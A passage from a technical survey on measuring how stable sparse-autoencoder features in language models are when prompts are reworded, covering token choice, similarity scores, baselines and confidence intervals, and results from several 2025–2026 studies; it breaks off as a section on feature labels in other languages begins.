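Many studies read the sparse code at the last token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole prompt. But the last token often changes with the variant. For the jacket request, it is a question mark in the original, "week" when the punctuation is missing, and a colon when the prompt ends with "Answer:". A feature may then drop out only because the researcher has compared activations at different tokens.

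Reading at a word that appears in every variant avoids this. Mei and Ma marked a phrase that every version of a prompt had to contain exactly once, and read the code at the phrase's last token, wherever added text had moved it. But a full paraphrase or translation may not contain the word. Text added after the word also can't affect the code there, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding a sentence to the end of the jacket request would leave the code at "jacket" unchanged, so the perfect score wouldn't be evidence of stability.

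The alternative is to combine all the tokens by taking each feature's mean or maximum activation across them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the mean dilutes a signal present at only a few tokens, while the maximum is sensitive to outliers. In that study's tests of how well activations identify a text's subject, the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance ones. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training examples for a language model, found that the last token worked slightly better than the mean.

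Those results concern the features' usefulness rather than their stability. For comparing active sets, Karne found that only the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Taking the maximum over tokens gave nearly all pairs of texts almost the same active set, and taking the mean gave erratic results from layer to layer.

A node in a circuit stands for a feature at a particular position, so the stability test should read the feature at the token that has the same role in each variant. If the circuit uses a feature at the subject of a sentence, the feature's average activation over the whole sentence is of little help.

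### When length looks like instability

Averaging can also make a feature drop out because the text got longer. Some researchers average the residual stream vectors first and then apply the encoder. Before the selection step the encoder is linear apart from a constant, so for $T$ tokens the score of the averaged vector $\bar{x}$ is the average of the scores:

$$\pi_i(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_i(x_t).$$

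A feature with a threshold of 1.5 might score 6 at one important token and 0 everywhere else. In a text of three tokens, its average score is 2, so it is active. In a text of six tokens, its average is 1, so it is inactive, even though it still scores 6 at that token.

Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on averaged vectors of this kind. They asked GPT-4o to keep the length similar, which limits the problem. But their SAEs had learned to reconstruct single-token vectors, so the dropout rates may differ at the individual positions that circuits use.

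Length matters even when one reads a single token, because a shorter text gives the model less context. When Tian and colleagues cut each feature's examples down to ten tokens on either side of the activating token, many features were no longer active on them. Later tokens can't affect the activation, so the missing earlier text must have been the cause. They kept only features that had at least 15 examples and were active on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This excluded 51% of features from the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs they tested and 79% from the widest, so their sensitivity figures may favour simpler features.

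A change of spelling or script can also change the number of tokens. In Karne's later study, Serbian took about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin letters. The difference in token count had a correlation of −0.17 with the overlap of the active features, so it explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Checking this correlation takes little enough work to do routinely, although it can't detect effects of *which* tokens changed.

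### Abstract and concrete words in Gemma 3 270M

An independent researcher's experiments on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, show how these choices affect a result. The researcher tested whether the model uses different features for abstract and concrete concepts, and read them with a layer 15 SAE of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 3 models. The test used ten abstract terms, such as "censorship" and "immigration policy", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". A feature counted as biased towards one group if its mean activation on that group was at least 50 and at least twice its mean activation on the other group.

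The original prompts used a different frame for each group, as in "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and "One of the components of limestone is". A feature for debates would separate these groups regardless of how the model represented the terms themselves. The researcher therefore added four frames that both groups shared, such as "Limestone is" and "Tell me about limestone", for 100 prompts in total. The groups shared about 6% of their active features under the original frames and 17 to 24% under the new ones, so the original frames had exaggerated the separation but did not account for all of it.

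In at least four of the five frames, 57 features were biased towards the concrete words and 18 towards the abstract words. In all five, 33 were biased towards the concrete words and 4 towards the abstract words. The researcher suggested that physical things have fairly fixed representations, while representations of abstract ideas depend more on context.

That may be right, but the test allows other explanations. With only ten words in a group, one word can decide the result. For example, a feature with an activation of 1,000 on "blood" and 0 on everything else has a mean of 100 for the concrete group, so it passes. One of the 57 features was labelled "blood", one of the ten words. Shuffling the words between the groups and counting again would show how many features pass by chance. The frames also changed the token being read, because the last token was the end of the test word in two frames,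 "is" in two others and a colon in the fifth.

Judging by their labels in Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, roughly 30% of the robust features seemed to track surface properties of the words. One was apparently active for the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain. Changing the frame could not have removed this feature, because "limestone" contains an m in every frame. This test can show that a feature doesn't depend on the surrounding phrase, but it cannot separate the word from the concept. To separate the two, the researcher would need to replace "limestone" with a description or a translation, and add abstract words that contain an m.

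The next test used each word alone, with no frame. The groups again separated, with an overlap of about 15%, but the correlation between a feature's bias on bare words and its bias in full prompts was only 0.211. The distinction between the groups was more stable than the features that carried it. Ten of the 20 terms consist of several tokens, such as "lim" and "estone". The researcher expected these to have a lower correlation than the single-token words, but it was higher, at 0.384 against 0.080. The researcher attributed this to short words like "trunk" more often having several meanings, but with ten terms of each kind, other differences between them could also be responsible.

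Finally, the researcher took about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing the words and read the code at the word instead of the last token. The overlap between the groups rose to about 33%, but this is hard to compare with the earlier figures because the token position also changed. All 75 robust features were active somewhere in these sentences, which the researcher considered the strongest result of the series.

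This test is weak because a feature passes if it activates in any one of the sentences. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens would have a 94% chance of being active at least once in 280 independent readings, since $1 - 0.99^{280} \approx 0.94$. The researcher also had not checked whether the features still favoured the same group. A stronger test would compare how often each "concrete" feature is active at the word in sentences about limestone, volcanoes and the rest with how often it is active at the abstract words.

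## Scoring how much the features change

Suppose an SAE has only five features. At the chosen token, their activations are (10, 6, 3, 1, 0) on the original prompt and (9, 6, 3, 0, 1) on a variant. Feature 4 is no longer active, and feature 5 has become active. Whether this counts as a small or large change depends on the score.

| Score | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
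| Cosine similarity | Did the strong features keep their relative strengths? | 0.99 |
| Jaccard overlap | How far do the two codes use the same features? | 0.60 |
| Top-4 overlap | How many of the four strongest features are still among the four strongest? | 0.75 |
| Feature sensitivity | How often does one feature stay active? | 0.6 for feature 4, over five variants |
| Mean and spread | How strongly and how steadily is one feature active? | Mean 1.0, standard deviation 1.0 for feature 4, over the same five |

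### Comparing two whole codes

Write $f$ for the original code and $f'$ for the variant's. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(f,f') = \frac{\sum_i f_i f'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i f_i'^2}} = \frac{90+36+9}{\sqrt{146}\,\sqrt{127}} \approx 0.99 .$$

It lies between 0 and 1, because activations are never negative, and it stays the same if every activation doubles.

Jaccard overlap ignores strength. If $A$ and $A'$ are the two active sets, it divides the number of features in both by the number in either:

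$$J(A,A') = \frac{|A\cap A'|}{|A\cup A'|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 .$$

A variant with activations (1, 6, 3, 10, 0) would have the same four active features as the original, so their Jaccard overlap would be 1, but their cosine similarity would be only 0.45.

Jaccard also leaves out features that are inactive on both prompts. This matters because nearly all features in a real dictionary are inactive at any one token. If the example came from an SAE with 16,384 features, 99.99% of them would have kept their on or off state. Inactive features also dilute averages over the dictionary. Mei and Ma show that if $k$ of $F$ features change by an average of $a$, the mean change over the dictionary is only about $(k/F)\,a$.

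A Jaccard overlap of 0.60 doesn't mean that 40% of the features were lost. Only one of the original four dropped out, and the newcomer lowered the score further. Mei and Ma therefore also report losses and additions separately:

$$\text{inactive fraction} = \frac{|A\setminus A'|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{newly active fraction} = \frac{|A'\setminus A|}{|A'|} .$$

Both are 0.25 here. If the set in the denominator is empty, they treat the fraction as undefined instead of entering a zero.

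The distinction matters when a variant adds information. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put adjectives in front of nouns and read the features at the noun. They reasoned that "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Jaccard would fall even if the code did exactly that, so they measured only the share of the original features that was lost. They note that some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE if the adjective adds features.

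Top-k overlap compares the $k$ strongest features. With $I_k(f)$ for that set, the formula in Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, amounts to

$$O_k(f,f') = \frac{|I_k(f)\cap I_k(f')|}{k} .$$

The example gives 3/4 for $k=4$ but 1 for $k=3$, so the score means little unless the researcher reports $k$. If exactly $k$ features are active on each prompt, as is usual in a TopK SAE, this score and Jaccard can be calculated from each other, because $J = O_k/(2-O_k)$. For $k=4$, the example gives $J = 0.75/1.25 = 0.60$.

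### Following one feature

An ablation acts on particular features, so a circuit needs a score for each of them. Huang and colleagues write the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,f_i(x)>0}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[f_i(x')>0\big],$$

where $x$ is now a text and $\mathrm{Para}(x)$ is the distribution of its paraphrases. To estimate it, one takes each text on which the feature is active, finds the share of its paraphrases on which the feature is still active, and averages over the texts. One minus the sensitivity is the dropout rate.

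Tian and colleagues instead calculate the share of newly generated, similar texts that activate the feature. They generate ten texts per feature, so the score moves in steps of 0.1. For a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.6, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.15. The score is precise enough to average over thousands of features, but too rough to decide whether a particular feature belongs in a circuit.

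The single variant in the example can show only that feature 4 dropped out once. Suppose four more variants give the following activations.

| Feature | Original | Five variants | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9, 10, 11, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

Feature 4 is active on three of the five variants, which gives 0.6 for this prompt. Its mean equals its activation on the original, so the mean alone would suggest that nothing had changed. The spread shows otherwise, since it is as large as the mean. Mei and Ma avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute change from the original,

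$$h_i = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|f_i(x_v)-f_i(x_0)\big| ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt and $V$ the set of variants. For feature 4 this is 0.8, although the signed changes add up to zero.

A feature can have a low mean activation because it often drops out or because it is always weakly active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates these cases by reporting how often a feature is active and its mean activation when active. For feature 4, these figures are 0.6 and 1.67.

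To score many features together, one can either pool every pair of a feature and a sentence or average the features' individual scores. Karne pools the pairs and reports the share in which the feature is not active on the new version of the sentence. Pooling gives more weight to features that are active on many texts. If one feature is active on 90 texts and stays active on every new version, and another is active on 10 and stays active on half of the new versions, the pooled sensitivity is 0.95, but the average over the two features is 0.75.

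### How cosine can hide a dropout

Cosine similarity weights each feature by roughly the square of its activation. If feature $i$ drops out and everything else stays the same,

$$\cos(f,f') = \sqrt{1-\frac{f_i^2}{\sum_j f_j^2}} .$$

Losing feature 4 alone leaves a cosine of 0.997, and even losing feature 3 leaves 0.97.

A circuit may still depend on feature 4. A feature's effect on the output depends on both its activation and what later layers do with it, so a weakly active feature can have a large effect. Ablating feature 4 on the variant does nothing, however high the cosine similarity. Jaccard similarity can mislead in the same way because, as Huang and colleagues point out, two sets of active features can overlap heavily and still differ in the one feature that an audit follows.

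Conversely, a low score for the whole code is no evidence that a particular feature has dropped out. Li and colleagues asked a language model for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average top-k overlap with the original was only 66 to 73%, depending on the model and SAE, but the strongly active features that they tracked individually never switched off.

Whole-code scores can also be poor guides to downstream effects. Mei and Ma trained a linear classifier on SAE features to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and measured how far each kind of edit moved prompts towards the wrong answer. The rank correlation between this movement and the change in whole-code cosine was 0.083 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.024 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they weighted each feature's change by its classifier coefficient, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.90, even though they calculated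 the weighted changes and the movement on different variants. Cosine was at a disadvantage in this test because it has no sign, so it can't distinguish a change that helps the classifier from one that hurts it. It would have the same problem with circuits, because a circuit's nodes can raise or lower the metric.

### Floors and ceilings

The baseline for Jaccard overlap is the overlap between unrelated prompts, which averaged 0.13 in Karne's tests on Gemma 3 27B. Two random sets of 20 features from the same 16,384-feature dictionary would overlap by less than 0.001 on average. Real prompts overlap far more because any two sentences share some grammar and structure, so a baseline from random sets would be too low.

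*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches features from two SAEs by the Jaccard overlap of the tokens on which they are active, and calls a feature novel if its best match is below 0.1. Random sets of tokens of the same size, used as a control, often fell below 0.1 too, so part of the apparent novelty came from how rarely the features were active. Jaccard overlap between lists of prompts that activate a feature could be low for the same reason.

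The researcher also shouldn't choose the unrelated prompts by their score. Li and colleagues selected pairs whose overlap started below 0.30, or 0.35 for the smaller Gemma model. That suited their aim of seeing how far they could raise the overlap, but the average of such pairs would be too low to use as a floor.

Sensitivity needs a floor as well. When Huang and colleagues checked rare features on true paraphrases, 69% of active cases stayed active. On paraphrases of a *different* text, 45% did. Their training method raised the first figure to 75.5% and the second to 50.7%, so the gap between them barely moved, from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from features being active more often in general. The answer depends partly on the correction, though. One can also express the score as a share of the room between floor and ceiling,

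$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}} ,$$

and with a ceiling of 1 this rises from 0.43 to 0.50. Their floor is probably high because averaging over tokens makes unrelated texts look more alike. In Karne's single-token readings, features missed 77 to 96% of unrelated sentences.

A better ceiling than 1 is the average overlap among several prompts of the same kind. Running an identical prompt twice gives an identical code, and so an overlap of 1, but that ceiling is often too strict because it treats all ordinary variation between prompts as instability. To test the effect of a "Question:" and "Answer:" layout, a researcher could write several plain versions of the jacket request and compare them with each other, then with versions in the new layout. If the average overlap is 0.65 among the plain versions and 0.60 between the plain versions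 and those in the new layout, the layout has reduced the overlap by 0.05, rather than the 0.40 implied by a ceiling of 1.

The way features are selected can also lower the maximum score. A feature that passed Tian and colleagues' filter may still miss up to a tenth of its own shortened examples, so for some features 0.9 is a more realistic maximum than 1.

### Checking whether the model or the SAE moved

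A change in the sparse code may reflect a change in the residual stream, or the SAE may have exaggerated a small one. To find out, one can compare the raw vectors $x$ and $x'$ at the same token, using

$$\cos(x,x') = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert} .$$

Bolik and colleagues calculated this and the Jaccard overlap of the active features at the same word positions. The two measures gave related but not identical rankings of word similarity.

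The unscaled cosine and Jaccard scores are not directly comparable, because residual stream vectors often have a large component in common, which can give even unrelated prompts a high cosine. For example, a paraphrase might score 0.98 on cosine and 0.60 on Jaccard, while unrelated prompts score 0.80 and 0.10. With ceilings of 1, the paraphrase's rescaled scores are 0.90 and 0.56. This would suggest that the SAE magnified the change, but the comparison is rough because cosine measures an angle and Jaccard counts features.

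If both rescaled scores fall sharply, the model itself probably represents the two prompts differently. If the raw vectors change a lot but the code barely changes, the change may be in the part of the vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The code would then look stable even though the vectors differ in a way the model can still use.

Li and colleagues made this comparison with a linear classifier instead of a cosine. They trained it on the model's raw activations to detect one broad property, such as whether a headline was about business. They then changed one token in each text, choosing the change that most disturbed the SAE features. The classifier's rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the property was mostly still present in the raw activations. But a classifier for such a broad property could easily overlook the loss of finer detail, and a feature in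 a circuit may represent that detail.

### Rare features and features that are nearly always active

A single average over all features can hide large differences between them. Huang and colleagues group features by how often they are active. Rare features are active on 0.5 to 5% of activation vectors, medium ones on 5 to 50%, and common ones on at least half. Of the 12,288 features in their main GPT-2 SAE, 2,599 were rare, 511 medium and only 24 common. Most of the others were active too seldom to score reliably, so the three averages leave out nearly three quarters of the features that were ever active.

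Common features score well partly because they are active on so many tokens. A feature that is active on 60% of all tokens would have a sensitivity of about 0.6 even on random text. But frequency doesn't always predict sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between the two in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. This result is hard to compare with Huang and colleagues' because Tian and colleagues' SAE uses JumpReLU instead of TopK, and their filter had already removed many features.

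*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, some of these tracked a token's position in the sentence or its part of speech, and others were related to how uncertain the model was about the next token. Rewording a prompt will often leave such features active, whether or not the meaning changes.

A few always-on features can raise the Jaccard similarity considerably. Suppose a prompt and its paraphrase each have 20 active features. Ten of these are always on, and the two prompts share 4 of the other 10. The Jaccard similarity is then 14/26, or 0.54. Without the always-on features, it is 4/16, or 0.25.

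It is better to report these features as a separate group than to remove them from the analysis. When Sun and colleagues deleted the directions these features span from the residual stream and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned almost no features of this kind. The features therefore seem to reflect something in the model rather than an accident of SAE training, and a circuit may well need them.

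### Confidence intervals

Five variants of each of 100 prompts give 500 comparisons, but not 500 independent ones. Variants of a prompt share its subject and much of its vocabulary, so if a feature drops out on one, it is more likely to drop out on the others. With $m$ variants per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between their results, the variance of the average is larger than for independent comparisons by a factor of

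$$1+(m-1)\,r .$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the factor is 3, and the 500 comparisons are worth about 167.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for this. It draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, includes all the variants of each prompt drawn, and recalculates the average. This is repeated several thousand times, and the reported interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Mei and Ma used 5,000 resamples and kept the set of SAEs fixed, so their intervals apply to new prompts of the same kind but not to new SAEs.

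The unit to resample depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Karne resampled features, because one feature can appear in many feature–sentence pairs, and found that resampling individual pairs gave narrower intervals. Huang and colleagues trained five SAEs and reported the standard error across them, which was 0.017 for the rare-feature sensitivity of their ordinary SAEs. This error reflects differences between training runs but not the choice of texts. The drop of 0.12 on new texts was about seven times as large as the error.

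The number of variants also affects how reproducible the score is. Mei and Ma divided 15 variants between selecting features and evaluating them. The score's split-half reliability was 0.80 with five variants for selection and ten for evaluation, but 0.68 with ten for selection and five for evaluation. Using most of the variants to select features leaves too few to measure them well.

### Fixing a pass mark in advance

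There is no agreed score above which a feature counts as stable across prompts. Work on retraining does use cutoffs. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired when its direction has a cosine above 0.7 with one from another training run. This cutoff doesn't carry over to sparse codes, because two codes can have a cosine of 0.99 even when the feature of interest is active in only one of them.

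A pass mark has to come from the use. Suppose a researcher wants all four features of a circuit to be active together on at least 80% of paraphrases. The direct test is to count how often that happens. If only the separate sensitivities are available, there is a bound that holds however the dropouts depend on each other:

$$P(\text{all active}) \ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-S_i) .$$

Four features with a sensitivity of 0.95 each are therefore enough to guarantee 80%.

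If a feature stays active on one paraphrase of each of 60 independent prompts, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 0.95, since $0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$. If one dropout is allowed, the same conclusion takes 93 prompts. Ten paraphrases are too few to test for a sensitivity of 0.95, because a feature with a sensitivity of 0.8 would stay active on all ten about 11% of the time.

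Before looking at the results, the researcher should write down the kinds of prompt variant, the token at which to read the feature, the score, its floor and ceiling, and the pass mark. The lower end of the score's confidence interval should be above the pass mark on prompts that weren't used to choose the features. Someone who only wants to decide which features to examine first can rank them without a pass mark. A monitor for harmful requests needs a strict pass mark and a limit on how often the feature is active on harmless text.

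## What tests of changed wording have found

Published results on changed wording can look contradictory because the tests measured different things. One test measured changes across a whole sparse code and found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed about 30% of a prompt's strongest features. Another tracked individual features that had already passed a filter and found that the average feature stayed active on about nine out of ten new texts that resembled its usual ones.

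### How much of the active set changes

The table shows the whole-code results of three studies on one scale, Jaccard overlap. Li and colleagues reported top-k overlaps of 66.2 to 73.4%, which are converted here.

| Change | Study | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym for one word | Li and colleagues | 0.49–0.58 |
| Different word of the same type, such as another name | Mei and Ma | 0.78 |
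| Extra punctuation | Mei and Ma | 0.69 |
| Extra sentence before the prompt, or a wrapper around it | Mei and Ma | 0.36–0.39 |
| Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters | Karne | 0.73 |
| English paraphrase | Karne | 0.63 |
| Russian instead of Serbian, both in Cyrillic | Karne | 0.50 |
| Russian paraphrase of an English sentence | Karne | 0.39 |
| Unrelated sentence | Karne | 0.13 |

These figures probably differ because the studies used different models and SAEs and read different tokens, not because one synonym disturbs the code more than a full paraphrase does. Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the code at the end, where every replaced word could affect it. Mei and Ma read it at a fixed phrase inside the prompt, where edits later in the prompt can't affect it. Comparisons between rows from the same study are safer.

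In Mei and Ma's tests, adding text around a prompt switched off more features than making small edits to it. Adding a wrapper or a sentence, such as "The office window was closed before lunch," switched off 45 to 49% of the features that had been active at the phrase, compared with 19% for punctuation edits and 13% for word replacement.

Karne's figures are averages over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, for 300 sentences. Changing only the script of a Serbian sentence reduced feature overlap less than paraphrasing an English sentence did. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording, still had an average overlap of 0.39, three times the baseline of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in one layer, but the average is the fairer figure to compare with the baseline.

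### Strong features and weak ones

Besides measuring the overlap, Li and colleagues followed five features per text. They chose the features with the highest activation to test whether a synonym would switch them off, and those with the lowest to test whether a synonym would switch them on. No synonym did either in any of the five combinations of model and SAE.

This is compatible with a 30% change in the strongest features overall. Suppose 50 features are active on a text and a synonym replaces 15 of them. The five strongest can easily be among the 35 that remain, because their scores would have to fall a long way before they dropped out, while a feature just above the cutoff can drop out after a small change. The synonym results therefore suggest that most of the turnover happens among weakly active features, although Li and colleagues didn't track those individually.

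The result for the lowest features means much less. Li and colleagues suspect that many of them are dead, meaning that no text activates them, so changing the wording would have no effect. Testing features from the middle of the range would be more informative for circuit work. Stability under ordinary synonyms also doesn't protect features from an adversary, who can usually switch off even strongly active ones by searching for a disruptive token.

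Li and colleagues' wider framework depends on an assumption about meaning. If $d_x$ is the number of token edits between two texts and $d_c$ the difference in their meaning, they assume that

$$L_1\,d_x(x,x') \;\le\; d_c(x,x') \;\le\; L_2\,d_x(x,x')$$

for two positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. Perfect paraphrases break the left-hand side. They differ by many tokens but not at all in meaning, so $d_c$ is zero while $L_1 d_x$ is positive. The right-hand side can survive, but only if $L_2$ is large enough to cover cases like "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe", where one small edit reverses the claim. With so large a constant, the bound no longer guarantees that a small edit makes a small difference.

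The assumption matters most when the replacement token can be anything, because a large change in the code may then be a correct response to a large change in meaning. The synonym test depends on it much less, since it requires only that a good synonym roughly preserve the meaning of a sentence.

### Changes that repeat

Mei and Ma's redistribution sensitivity score (RSS) is used to find features that change in the same way each time someone adds a sentence to a prompt. The name is easily confused with feature sensitivity, which is nearly the opposite, because a high feature sensitivity means that a feature stays active, while RSS selects features that change a lot.

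For each feature $i$, one records the change in activation on each of $n$ variants. Let $n_i^+$ be the number of clear increases and $n_i^-$ the number of clear decreases, where "clear" means larger than 0.00001. Then

$$r_i = \frac{n_i^+ + n_i^-}{n}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\max(n_i^+,\,n_i^-)}{n_i^+ + n_i^-}$$

are the share of variants on which the feature responds and the share of those responses that go the same way. Mei and Ma take the 400 features with the largest average absolute change, discard any with $r_i$ or $c_i$ below 0.8, and keep up to 20 of the largest that remain. The average absolute change of these features is the summary score, MeanRSS.

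RSS doesn't measure dropout. Feature 4 in the previous section's example had an activation of 1 on the original prompt and 0, 1, 2, 0 and 2 on five variants. Its activation changed on four of the five, so $r_4 = 0.8$, but two changes were increases and two were decreases, so $c_4 = 0.5$. It therefore fails RSS, even though it dropped out twice. A feature that falls from 10 to 8 on every variant would pass, although it never drops out.

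Mei and Ma applied the score to 1,000 short English prompts and 27 public SAEs, covering eight models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They edited each prompt in six ways, with five versions of each kind of edit and three examples of each version. Because activations have different scales in different SAEs, Mei and Ma divided each SAE's six results by the average of those six.

| Kind of edit | Normalised MeanRSS |
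|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | 1.47 |
| Distracting task | 1.34 |
| Instruction wrapper | 1.20 |
| Format wrapper | 1.16 |
| Punctuation | 0.53 |
| Word replacement | 0.31 |

The average response to context and wrappers was higher than the average response to local edits in all 27 SAEs and, after averaging over SAEs, for all 1,000 prompts. When Mei and Ma stopped Pythia-70M from attending to the added context, the response fell to between 5 and 10% of its original size, so the change at the phrase came mostly from information that attention carried forward.

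Some of this change is reasonable. One distracting sentence is an instruction to ignore a note about bicycles, so it might activate features for bicycles. The wrapper "Restate and answer this same request" changes the task. None of the six edits rewords the whole request, so the ranking doesn't show where a full paraphrase would fall.

Mei and Ma also found that the selected features moved in the predicted direction on new examples of the same edits 95.2% of the time, against 75.8% for random sets of the same size from the same 400 candidates. The figure was 89.4% when the researchers held out an entire version of the edit instead of individual examples. These percentages measure how predictable the changes are, so a feature that weakened every time someone added a sentence would score 100%, even though it would be a poor choice for a circuit that has to work with and without that sentence.

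Features also have to be selected again for each prompt and each kind of edit. The sets of features that responded to two kinds of edit had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.35. A researcher can therefore use RSS to identify unstable features on a particular prompt, but not to produce a list of features to remove from the dictionary.

### When classification survives

A change in the sparse code doesn't necessarily affect whatever uses it. Mei and Ma tested this with their classifiers for harmful prompts, which they trained on unaltered prompts and then left fixed. Each classifier multiplies feature activations by learned weights, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold, so the contribution of each feature's change to a change in the total can be calculated exactly.

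The edits reversed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of edit. The classifiers still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time under every edit. Even context and wrappers, which had replaced much of the active set in the larger study, left most decisions unchanged.

When decisions did change, a few features accounted for much of the difference. On average, the features that RSS selected contributed about twice as much as those with the largest classifier weights (0.240 against 0.110 in Gemma 3 4B, and 0.370 against 0.188 in Llama 3.1 8B). A feature with a large weight adds nothing to the change in the total if its activation stays the same.

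Mei and Ma then reset the selected features, typically about 20, to their values on the unaltered prompt. This corrected 72% of the classifier's errors on altered prompts in both models. Resetting features selected on the same prompts for a different kind of edit corrected about 60%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on matching the edit. Resetting features that were often unstable across the whole collection of prompts corrected few errors.

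This restoration changed only the classifier's sum. Nobody put the restored values back into the residual stream or ran the rest of the language model on them. The result therefore shows which features the classifier used, but it is not evidence that the language model uses them or that restoring them would change whether it refuses a request. In a circuit intervention, the edit would have to pass through the later layers, which might compensate for it or be unaffected by it.

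The same features also helped predict which prompts would cause repeated errors. Ranking cases by the prompt's original distance from the threshold placed a random failing case above a random non-failing one 86.3% of the time in Gemma and 90.1% in Llama. Subtracting the shift caused by the selected features from that distance raised these rates to 93.5% and 95.8%. The calculation uses each prompt's correct label, so it suits auditing a classifier afterwards but not monitoring one in use.

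In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) also found that classification could still work when the wording changed. They looked for features in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their main source was SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. A classifier using a single SAE feature reached about 80% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the residual stream reached about 90%.

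One test used five new versions of the prompt template. One version began "Please read this passage and respond to the query that follows", and others replaced labels such as "Passage" with "Excerpt" or "Content". Neither kind of classifier was sensitive to these changes, but the passages and questions themselves stayed the same word for word.

The template test also can't detect dropout, because it used scores from before the selection step. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and the classifier's cutoff is 0.5. If a new template lowers the score from 2 to 1, the feature becomes inactive and a circuit would lose it, but the classifier gives the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

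Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. Several features selected on SQuAD also worked well on equations in which a variable might be undefined, and a few matched the linear classifier on another set of passage questions. The SQuAD features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Selecting features separately on each dataset always found one with an accuracy above 80%, but these were not the ones selected on SQuAD. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

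The linear classifiers also transferred unevenly, so the SAEs are not the only cause. The datasets differ in subject, layout and the reason a question has no answer, so this test is much broader than a change of wording. Still, it shows the risk of naming a feature based on one dataset. A researcher who found a feature on SQuAD, confirmed it on five templates and called it "the answerability feature" would claim more than the evidence supports.

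### Single features on new texts

Tian and colleagues tested individual features directly. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short examples with the activating tokens marked and had it write ten new texts meant to activate the feature. They left out any description of the feature because automatic descriptions were sometimes too general, and adding them made the new texts less likely to activate it.

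Most of the features tested did well. Among 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Features in the larger dictionaries missed about 14% of new texts on average, roughly double the 7% missed in the smaller ones. Among SAEs with the same dictionary size, those that allowed more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

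Tian and colleagues also ran the test on 112 smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity in every design, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, wider SAEs still had lower sensitivity when they gave each SAE the same mix of common and uncommon features, and when they changed the filter that removes features inactive on their own shortened examples. Li and colleagues' synonym results are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Top-k overlap fell from 73.4% in a narrower SAE to 70.9% in a wider one for Gemma 2 2B, and from 71.5% to 68.7% for Gemma 2 9B.

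Even features that looked easy to interpret could be unreliable. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Chance can't explain this many low scores, because if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would score 0.5 or less. Eight of these features scored zero, and for three of them Tian and colleagues suspect that the activating word came too early in the new texts, with little context before it.

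The averages probably overstate how well features survive paraphrase. The new texts have the same subject as the examples and can repeat the word that activates the feature. In the study's opening illustration, the feature is active on "watermelon", and every new text also contains "watermelon". This tests whether the feature stays active in a new context, but not whether it would be active on a description of the fruit that avoids the word. The filter also excluded rare features, which do much worse on true paraphrases in TopK SAEs.

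### Labels in other languages

Researchers usually know a feature by its label, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. A label such as "Olympic athletes" suggests that the feature is active whenever a text is about Olympic athletes. Karne tested this on features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a subject rather than a language or spelling. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

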